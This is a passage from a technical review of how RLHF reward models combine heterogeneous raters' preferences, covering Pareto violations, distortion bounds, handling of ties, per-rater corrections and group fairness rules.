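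In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain why a reward model can violate a unanimous preference to fit the majority better on other pairs. When raters disagree, the loss penalises large reward differences in either direction, which limits the size of the weights. Within that limit, pairs that are far apart or that point in a common direction have more influence on the fitted weights.

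They also prove that weak Pareto can fail with more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and, given a suitable limit on the size of the parameters, neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Their polynomial example needs only two features and three raters, but the number of answers grows with the degree, from 8 at degree 2 to 112 at degree 10. A company that uses a larger model on the same data might therefore avoid that particular failure.

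The near-copies also limit what the original counterexample implies about thresholds. The counterexample assumes that raters reliably prefer the copy of c, however small the difference. With ordinary Bradley-Terry noise, nobody would notice so small a difference, and the version of weak Pareto that counts only noticed differences would not apply. Unanimity is rare in a large group anyway, as Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge. They are more interested in cases where a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, replace raters.

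Several methods restore Pareto or reduce violations of it. Ge and colleagues designed a voting rule that satisfies both of their conditions and still produces a weighted sum of features. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training method but change the data. They prove that, under further assumptions, weak Pareto holds if the comparisons all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, though majority consistency can still fail. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that, on synthetic and real data, violates both conditions less often than the usual linear fit.

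Since weak Pareto doesn't force a sum of utilities, none of these repairs does either.

### How much utility can pooling lose?

A ranking that sometimes disagrees with the sum might do little harm. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the harm in the worst case. It assumes that every user has utilities between 0 and 1 and the same noise scale. Distortion is the highest average utility any option could achieve divided by the average utility of the option a method selects, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half of the achievable utility.

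With a common noise scale, average utility is the sum of thresholds in different units, so we can restate their bounds in terms of thresholds. Let β be the log-odds with which a user chooses an option worth 1 over an option worth 0. The number of thresholds between the two options is β/ln 3. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

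D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

and a pooled reward model has a distortion of at most D².

| Thresholds between worst and best | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for a pooled reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 2.77 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 5.49 | 30 |
| 20 | 10.99 | 121 |

Pooling loses little when raters find even the best and worst options hard to tell apart. When utility differences are this small, a rater's probability of choosing an option rises almost linearly with the difference in utility, so averaging probabilities is nearly the same as averaging utilities. For larger differences, the curve flattens because a probability cannot exceed 1.

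The lower bound comes from a population whose pooled choices look indifferent. Suppose that 27 of 1,000 raters find one special answer five thresholds better than any other answer, while each of the other 973 finds it 0.05 thresholds worse. The total gain is about 135 thresholds and the total loss about 49. But the choices of the 27 confident raters and the 973 nearly indifferent ones cancel out, so every pair of answers has a pooled win rate of almost exactly 50%, and no method can find the special answer from these choices.

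Developers usually limit how far RLHF may change a language model's behaviour, and this can make the losses larger. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In their example, most users like answer c best and slightly prefer a to b, while a tiny minority likes only b. The original model almost never gives answer c, and the limit keeps c rare, so training can effectively only shift the model between a and b.

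Let β be 10, and let the minority be 2 users in 10,000. The average utility of a is 0.1 and that of b is 0.0002. Almost everyone chooses c over a or b, but the two minority users reliably choose b over c, so b beats c in 0.0245% of comparisons and a beats c in 0.0223%. If nearly all the data involve c, the fit gives b a higher reward than a, and training selects b, which has a five-hundredth of the achievable utility.

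This case is extreme, because comparisons between a and b have to be about 21,000 times rarer than comparisons of either with c. But it shows that the result depends on which pairs are compared as well as on who rates them. If the company's choice of one answer in a pair is correlated with its choice of the other, the distortion can be unbounded. Gölz and colleagues worry about this for Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

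They also analyse Nash learning, an alternative to reward models. It chooses a mixture of answers that wins, on average, at least half of its pooled comparisons against every other permitted mixture. Its distortion is exactly D, with or without a limit on how far the model may move, so no method can offer a better guarantee from one comparison per user. Nash learning still can't find the special answer in the population above.

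### When the majority finds the sum

The worst cases arise only in unusual populations. In *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, Pivato (2014) asks when majority voting selects the option with the highest sum of utilities. For each pair of options, a voter's gain is their utility from the first minus their utility from the second. The sum favours the first option if the mean gain is positive, and the majority favours it if the median gain is positive. If the mean and median have the same sign for every pair, the majority's ranking has no cycles at the top, and its winner also has the highest sum.

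The signs always agree when the mean gain is larger than the standard deviation of the gains. Pivato proves that the chance of a disagreement falls towards zero as the number of voters grows, if their utilities are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The chance is below 2.5% for 10,000 voters and seven options, with illustrative values for the constants in his bound.

Related results hold for noisy choices. Aouad and colleagues prove that if individual utilities are distributed symmetrically around their average, the majority of pooled choices favours the option with the higher average utility. They therefore propose fitting the reward model to the majority choice on each pair instead of the exact percentages. In a simulation with users modelled on real people, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. Siththaranjan and colleagues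 show that even the ordinary fit ranks answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for each, and a mild further condition holds.

All these results require a lack of skew. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, where skew is likely. Information about grants for low-income students matters a great deal to a few users and is a small nuisance to the rest. Suppose 20% of users gain 5 on the log-odds scale from seeing it and 80% lose 1. The average change is +0.2, but only 41.4% of pooled choices favour the information. The 80% would not notice their loss, since 1 is below the threshold.

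Sampling more users doesn't help, because the pooled rate gets closer to 41.4% and the company becomes more certain of the wrong answer. Noise in people's choices helps a little. If the 80% lost only 0.4 each, they would choose almost at random, and the information would win with 52.0%. If people always chose the option they liked better, the information would lose with 20%, however small the loss to the 80% was.

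Aouad and colleagues describe the same effect as a weight on raters. For a reward that is a weighted sum of normally distributed features, they prove that the standard fit weights each rater by the variability of that rater's choices, so people with firm preferences get less weight. Their formula doesn't support their further claim that the fit ignores the most confident raters in the limit. The weight shrinks only in inverse proportion to the strength of a rater's preferences, so the rater's total influence levels off. If utility differences between answers have a typical size of 1 in log-odds, making a rater's preferences ten times as strong roughly doubles that influence, and another factor of ten adds about 2%.

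### What comparisons can reveal about a sum

With one comparison per rater, even a better statistical method can't recover the sum from the same data. The three types in the first example produce a pooled rate of 51.8% and a sum of −1.6, but a population in which everyone has log-odds of +0.07 produces the same rate and a positive sum. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, however many there are. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs rankings for which the data look as if raters were indifferent. One answer has the highest expected reward, but the data don't show which one, and it could be any of them.

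Asking each rater a second time would separate disagreement between raters from noise, as the section on measurements showed, but it would not show how much each rater gains or loses.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repetitions are enough. They start from a formula for the log-odds of a rater who chooses a with probability p:

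log-odds = (p − (1−p)) + (p² − (1−p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1−p)³)/3 + …

The term pᵏ is the chance that a wins k times in a row, so a company can estimate the first k terms by asking each rater k times. It doesn't need to know each rater's p precisely, because the errors average out across raters. The first term alone gives the pooled win rate.

For the three types in the first example, the first term adds up to +0.11. The total is +0.01 with five terms and −0.07 with six, and it approaches the true sum of −1.6 as we add more. Six comparisons per rater would therefore be enough for this method to rank b above a, given enough raters.

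Aiyer and Shao prove that if two options have average utilities that differ by at least Δ, the number of repetitions must grow like log(1/Δ), and that this many are enough. Halving Δ therefore adds only a fixed number of repetitions, but the number of raters must grow much faster, roughly as 1/Δ². One of their methods stops at random and needs only a constant number of repetitions on average. In their synthetic experiments with decreasing gaps, that average was between 1 and 2.24.

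The practical obstacle is that companies rarely ask anyone the same question twice. Aiyer and Shao note that 90,000 people cast the 240,000 votes in Chatbot Arena's data from January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. Their proof also treats repeated choices as independent, but a rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it. The estimated chance would then be close to 0% or 100%, so a weak preference would look very strong.

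Aiyer and Shao assume that everyone has the same, known noise scale. If raters have different scales, their method still averages log-odds and so counts thresholds. It would then recover the sum recommended by Ng and by Argenziano and Gilboa, but not the average of the raters' original utilities. Weighting thresholds unequally would require information that comparisons don't contain.

Two other papers show that comparisons reveal little about the noise scale. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies each difference in reward by the rater's attention to it. Log-odds of 1.2 could come from a difference of 1.2 with full attention or a difference of 12 with a tenth of the attention, and neither more data nor a larger model would resolve the ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) finds the same ambiguity when each answer has its own average reward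 and amount of noise. It resolves this by adding two questions that each ask whether an answer exceeds a fixed standard. Such questions can put different answers on a common scale, but they can be used to compare raters only if the raters understand the standards in the same way.

Sparse data cause a further problem, even with a single rater. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that comparisons determine the difference between two answers' rewards only if a chain of comparisons connects the answers. If raters compare poems with poems and programs with programs, but never a poem with a program, their choices don't determine the difference between a poem's reward and a program's.

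### Which assumptions of the theorems fail

The table compares the assumptions behind the two summation theorems with the data a company usually has, which is a few answers per prompt and a few comparisons per rater.

| Assumption | Theorem | With few answers and sparse raters |
|---|---|---|
| The group's ranking is transitive | Ng | One reward function satisfies it; pooled win rates can form cycles |
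| WMP | Ng | Pooled win rates satisfy it; the fitted reward can violate it |
| Only the utilities of two options affect their order | Ng | Fails, since other answers and the choice of pairs can reverse the order |
| Options exist at every threshold step | Both | Fails, since a prompt has only a handful of answers |
| Some changes affect only one person | Argenziano and Gilboa | Rarely holds when everyone judges the same answers |
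| Everyone always has noticeably better and worse options | Argenziano and Gilboa | Fails, since every finite set has a best and a worst answer for each rater |

The third row covers the two-rater example. If the company removed c from the data, a would beat b with 51.9% and rank first, although neither rater's utilities for a and b would change.

The ranking can sometimes be determined even without intermediate answers. In that example, WMP determines the ranking within all three pairs, and each ranking agrees with the sum.

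With one comparison per rater, a company can't tell whether WMP applies to a pair. WMP applies if all raters prefer a and sometimes choose b by chance, but not if one rater in ten always chooses b, and either group could produce a pooled rate of 90% for a.

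## Experiments with ties, thresholds and rater identity

Developers usually discard some comparisons before they train a reward model. Wang and colleagues gave raters no tie option when they built NVIDIA's dataset HelpSteer3-Preference. A rater who saw no difference still had to call one answer "slightly better", which counted as +1 or −1. The researchers averaged the three scores they kept for each pair and rounded to a whole number. They released the pairs that rounded to 0 but didn't train on them.

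This rule and the researchers' filter for large disagreements together remove every split vote. Scores of +1, +1 and −1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0. Any wider split, such as +1, +1 and −2, spans more than two points, so the filter has already removed it. The three remaining raters therefore prefer the same answer in every pair that reaches the reward model. Two other raters may have strongly preferred the other answer, but the researchers dropped their scores as the furthest from the rest.

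Other developers drop near-ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes Meta's report on Llama 3, whose developers kept only pairs in which one answer was "better" or "significantly better". They used these pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The developers of Qwen2 had a reward model pick the best and worst of several answers. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for music, excludes ties from the first stage of training its reward model.

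Dropping ties can hide losses. Suppose again that one rater gains 1.2 thresholds from switching to x and three raters each lose 0.9. If their thresholds are sharp and they have a tie button, the company records one vote for x and three ties. If it drops the ties, x wins unanimously, although the sum of utilities falls by 1.5 thresholds. This amounts to using strong Pareto applied to what people notice, which the one-cent transfers refuted. Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer still gives x 62.5% of the vote.

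If the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and have to choose, only 40% of their choices favour x, so the company ranks y first, as the sum of utilities does. Forced choices between similar candidates add noise, as *SoliReward* (2025) argues for video reward models, but over many raters these choices also carry information about differences too small to notice reliably.

### A threshold inside the choice model

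In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties. They reasoned that a judge needs some minimum difference before declaring a preference. If d is the reward of a minus the reward of b, their model gives

P(a preferred) = 1 / (1 + θe^(−d)),

P(b preferred) = 1 / (1 + θe^d),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with ln θ subtracted from the gap, so ln θ acts as a threshold. When θ is 1, the threshold is zero and nobody reports a tie.

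Two equal options tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1). If θ is 3, they tie half the time, and the threshold is ln 3, or about 1.10. In the ordinary model, a gap of that size gives the better option a 75% choice rate. In the model with ties, the rater prefers the better option 50% of the time at this gap, reports a tie 40% of the time and prefers the worse option 10% of the time. In a semiorder, the rater would always report a tie at this gap.

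Because this threshold is soft, losses below it can still affect the votes. With θ at 3, each of the three raters who lose 0.9 thresholds would still report a preference for y in 47% of comparisons. After the company dropped ties, 63% of the remaining votes would favour y.

The next table shows what happens to a gap between two answers when every rater follows the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 3. The last three columns give the gap that a Bradley-Terry model would infer from unlimited data on that pair.

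| True gap | Ties dropped | Ties broken at random | Majority of three raters, ties broken at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 1.1 | 1.61 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 2.54 | 4.17 |

None of these practices reverses the order, but they change how much better one answer appears to be. When raters differ, this changes their relative influence. For example, at a gap of 0.2, well below most thresholds, a rater who never ties gives the better answer about 10 more votes than the worse one in 100 comparisons. A rater with θ = 9 declares a tie in most of those comparisons and gives the better answer fewer than 4 more votes than the worse one.

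If we used each rater's ln θ as the threshold in Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem and weighted the rater by its inverse, anyone who never presses the tie button would get infinite weight, because their threshold would be zero.

In 1970 Davidson proposed a rival model with no threshold. It makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two options' chances of winning. Among the votes that aren't ties, the log-odds then equal the true gap, so dropping ties wastes data but causes no distortion. Whether dropping ties exaggerates small differences therefore depends on why raters report ties.

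### Training with ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that breaking ties at random shrinks the inferred gap by at most ln((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.51 when θ is 3. They added a correction to DPO and trained on HH-RLHF, which has no ties. With θ set to 5, a 160-million-parameter model's accuracy in predicting the preferred answer rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. They appear to have chosen 5 for its accuracy on the test set, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would be on new data.

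With θ still at 5, they trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters and had two language models compare its answers with those of ordinary DPO. The corrected version won 55.8% of the decided comparisons when Llama 3 was the judge and 53.7% when Qwen2 was.

Liu and colleagues also wanted to train on actual ties, but they had no human labels for ties, so they asked the same two language models to provide them. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 marked 847 as ties and Qwen2 marked 3,553, so judges can differ fourfold in how often they declare a tie on the same pairs. They name the lack of human-labeled ties as the main limitation of their work.

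Chen and colleagues built both Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's into DPO. For translation, they had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear preference pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie.

Adding the ties to ordinary DPO lowered translation quality. With the same ties, the extended versions translated about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, while staying closer to the original model. They were also better at recognising ties. On new sentences, with the setting that worked best, the Rao-Kupper version correctly classified 72% of ties and 75% of clear pairs, compared with 33% and 87% for ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs.

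The size of the reward gaps on tied pairs is more informative about unnoticed differences. After training only on clear pairs, these gaps had a standard deviation of 13.2, so the model often assigned a probability close to 1 that one of two almost equal translations was better. Training with ties and the Rao-Kupper loss reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. A developer who discards close pairs therefore can't assume that the model will give them similar rewards.

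*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) argues against using the Rao-Kupper model for ties because it adds a parameter that someone has to tune and allows only three kinds of judgment, while companies often collect more. The paper also argues that a reward model doesn't need to predict ties. This is true if the aim is to rank answers for one typical rater. But adding up different people's thresholds would require a tie model, or repeated choices, to estimate each person's threshold.

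Later work on images and video uses ties reported by human raters. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model for video with θ set to 5, which implies that raters call two equally good videos a tie two thirds of the time. The loss pulls the rewards of tied videos together and keeps rewards far apart when one video is clearly better. Because θ is the same for everyone, the method can't distinguish raters with wide thresholds from those with narrow ones.

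*EditReward* (2025) treats some ties as conflicts between two criteria. If image A does better on one criterion and image B on the other, the method replaces the tie with two training examples, one labelled as a win for A and the other as a win for B. This made training smoother and gains on validation data more consistent. If the model gives each image a single overall score, the two opposite labels have the same effect as half a vote for each image. They record that the raters noticed a difference, but still pull the overall scores together.

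How a developer handles ties may also matter little. *RENEW* (2026) compares dropping ties with counting them as half a vote in three simulated puzzle environments, using 10,000 labels in each. The effect was small and inconsistent in direction. A program supplied the preferences and reported a tie only when two options had exactly the same error, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who miss small differences.

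These experiments all measure prediction, output quality or training behaviour, and none compares a sum of several people's utilities with another way of combining them.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

Some reward models predict a range of scores for an answer instead of one number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this approach. But according to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, an earlier model that gave each answer a bell curve of rewards performed only about as well as Bradley-Terry.

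*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tests whether such distributions match real disagreement. It compares the predicted scores with repeated human ratings of the same answers, including those in HelpSteer2, an earlier HelpSteer dataset. The predictions matched the ratings better than single scores or one distribution shared by all answers did. The predicted distributions also had several peaks more often when raters disagreed strongly. These results are better evidence that a model captures disagreement than accuracy on majority labels is, because a model can predict the majority well without representing the minority.

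A distribution of ratings still doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose half of the raters score answer a at 80 and the other half score it at 20, and answer b gets the same split. Every rater might give both answers the same score, or every rater might gain or lose 60 points when the company switches from a to b. Both answers average 50 in either case, so a sum of ratings ranks them equally. Applying WMP requires knowing which case is true, because half of the raters object to the switch in the second.

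Even the sum requires ratings on a common scale. A gap between 20 and 80 might represent one threshold for someone who uses the whole scale and five for someone who mostly gives ratings near the middle. *Diffusion Reward Models* matches the distribution of raw ratings, which does not solve this problem.

### One correction per rater

To put raters on a common scale, a developer has to know who gave which rating. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used PRISM, which records this, and analysed the scores of 1,394 people. He first trained one reward model on everyone's preferences. He then predicted each person's scores as

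score = slope × reward + offset,

with a separate slope and offset for each person. The slope is the number of rating points that the person gives per unit of reward, and the offset is the person's score for an answer with a reward of zero.

These estimates are less reliable for people who gave few ratings, so Raj moved each one towards the average of all raters, and moved it furthest for people with the least data. The typical prediction error was 23.3 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 25.5 when everyone shared one slope and one offset, a reduction of 8.6%. The reduction was 7.6% when he fitted the corrections to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones.

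Most of this gain is irrelevant to a sum of utilities. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. An offset adds the same amount to all of a person's scores, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's score from another's.

The slopes affect the size of each person's gains, but here they can't change the ranking. Everyone shares the same underlying reward, and all but one of the 1,394 slopes were positive, so practically everyone's predicted scores rank the answers in the same order. The sum, the minimum and majority rule then agree, so the experiment tests how well one can predict ratings but can't compare rules for combining raters. Raj's method also left accuracy on pairs at exactly 68.3%, as he had proved it must if the slopes are positive.

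A person's slope doesn't determine their threshold either, because the threshold also depends on how noisy their ratings are. Suppose one person gives 10 points per unit of reward and their repeated ratings of the same answer typically differ by 20 points, while another gives 5 points per unit and their repeated ratings differ by 5. Adding up raw scores gives the first person twice the weight of the second, but dividing each person's scores by their noise before adding gives the second twice the weight of the first. Raj estimated a separate slope for each person but a common level of noise.

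Individual corrections improved predictions for 71.9% of people and worsened them for 28.1%. Moving estimates towards the average is most likely to erase real differences for people with few ratings and unusual views, and Raj recommends checking the effect on minorities when rare views matter for a decision. With three ratings per person, individual corrections made predictions worse than a single correction for everyone did, and they became useful at five. Demographic groups were a poor substitute for individual data, since only gender, of six characteristics, had a reliable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the differences in offsets.

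Other methods learn several reward functions, which lets raters rank answers differently. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on raters with opposed tastes. A model trained on two raters, one who likes short answers and one who likes long ones, behaved very differently from a model trained on a single rater who likes both short and long answers but dislikes medium ones. The proposed remedy, a separate model for each rater, worked on synthetic data, but nobody had shown that it works at scale.

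*PrefMoE* (2026) combines several specialised reward networks and tests them on simulated control tasks. It did about as well as a similar single-network method when the comparisons came from 10 annotators, and substantially better when the same number came from 100. The score measures how well the resulting controller performs, so the result shows that a single network handles varied annotators poorly, but not whose preferences the controller satisfies.

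### More weight for steadier raters

A developer can also give each rater a separate noise scale while assuming that everyone shares one reward function. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) makes this scale depend on information about the rater. In effect, this multiplies the reward difference by a factor that is larger for raters whose choices follow the shared reward more closely.

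This gives steadier raters more weight, and when people have different interests, it gives them more weight than the threshold theorems do. Suppose a change lowers the utility of a steady rater, whose noise scale is 1, by 0.4 units and raises the utility of an erratic rater, whose noise scale is 2, by 1 unit. The table shows three ways to combine these changes. It is a calculation for small gaps, not a result from the literature.

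| Method | Steady rater | Erratic rater | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add utilities | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Add utilities divided by noise, which counts thresholds | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Fit one shared reward with known noise scales | −0.4 | +0.25 | −0.15 |

The shared fit counts a rater's steadiness twice. The erratic rater's choices lean only weakly towards the change, which halves their effect. The fit then treats those choices as less reliable evidence about the shared reward, which halves their effect again. This second discount makes sense if the raters are judging a question with a correct answer, such as whether a program runs. But if they want different things, it makes the fit reject a change that both other methods accept.

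The problem can be worse when the developer has to estimate the noise scales. If the model allows only positive factors, the best fit treats a person who reliably prefers the opposite of the shared reward as extremely erratic and gives them almost no weight. A model that allows negative factors would go further and count that person's choices as evidence for the answers they reject.

### Sums against other ways of combining raters

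*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, leaves open whether a developer should aim for average utility, the utility of a subgroup, a separate reward for each person or a compromise that protects against bad outcomes. Several experiments compare some of these aims, mostly using groups of raters rather than individuals.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, trained Gemma-2B-it, a small language model from Google, to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions, using Pew Research Center data on 2,554 questions. For each country, they scored the model by how closely its predictions matched that country's answers, then combined the scores by taking the average, the minimum or the maximum. They also tried an adaptive rule that gives more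 weight to countries whose answers the model has predicted poorly so far.

They report that the adaptive rule was consistently fairer, with competitive scores overall. Their measure of fairness is 1 when all countries have the same score and falls as the scores spread out, so it favours a rule designed to equalise them. The measure is also lenient, giving two countries with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 a fairness of 0.92. The adaptive rule switches to the plain average whenever fairness reaches 0.9, so some of its success may come from using the average.

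Every country's score comes from the same formula, so the scores share a common scale in a sense. But that scale measures how accurately the model predicts answers, not how much anyone cares about those answers. Two of the formulas are distances, for which a lower number means a better match, so it is unclear whether taking the minimum always protects the country with the worst predictions.

*APPA* (2026) likewise reports both the average and the minimum across groups. It first averages over the questions within each group, so a group can score well even if the model serves it very badly on a few questions.

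A group's training loss is an even less direct measure of its welfare. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes a 2024 method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, that minimises the largest loss of any group. Suppose a model perfectly predicts the choice probabilities of two groups, one of which chooses its preferred answer 90% of the time and the other 60%. The usual loss is 0.33 for the first group and 0.67 for the second. The method would concentrate on the second group because its choices are noisier, even if the model already serves both equally well. Counting thresholds tends to give more weight to the group whose choices are less noisy. Instead of using loss, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* compares each group's utility with the best that the group could achieve.

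*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) tests a training method, CurriPO, on populations of 12 and 100 individual users. The paper compares methods by the product of all users' satisfaction and by the satisfaction of the worst-off user. CurriPO had the highest product in all 16 settings and the highest satisfaction for the worst-off user in 15. Most of the other methods left at least one user with almost no satisfaction.

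The product has an advantage over the sum and the minimum because it doesn't require a common unit. If we multiply one user's satisfaction by ten in every outcome, all the products grow tenfold and their order stays the same. But the product does require a meaningful zero for each user, which thresholds can't provide. The comparison is also between training methods, so it shows that CurriPO serves the worst-off users better, but not that a developer should maximise the product instead of the sum.

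Aouad and colleagues come closest to testing how well a company could recover a sum. They simulated 200 people, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 questions, and had GPT-4o-mini estimate how likely each was to choose one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. They calculated each person's utilities from these probabilities and used the average as the correct result. They then generated individual choices and checked which training method came closest to that average.

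The reward in this experiment is a direction in a space of features. The ordinary pooled fit was 63 degrees away from the correct direction, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. Fitting the majority's choices reduced this to 41 degrees. Aouad and colleagues also used rater identity to sort people into groups with separate reward functions. This beat pooling when there were two groups but did worse with three or five, perhaps because each group then had too little data. Fitting the majority's choices beat the grouping method without using rater identity.

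In this simulation everyone has the same noise scale, so the average utility counts each person's thresholds equally, as Ng's sum does. Every method is supposed to recover this average, but the experiment doesn't test whether it is the right goal. The thresholds come from GPT-4o-mini's estimates. If its predictions are less confident for some people's choices, those people's simulated preferences are weaker and count for less in the average.
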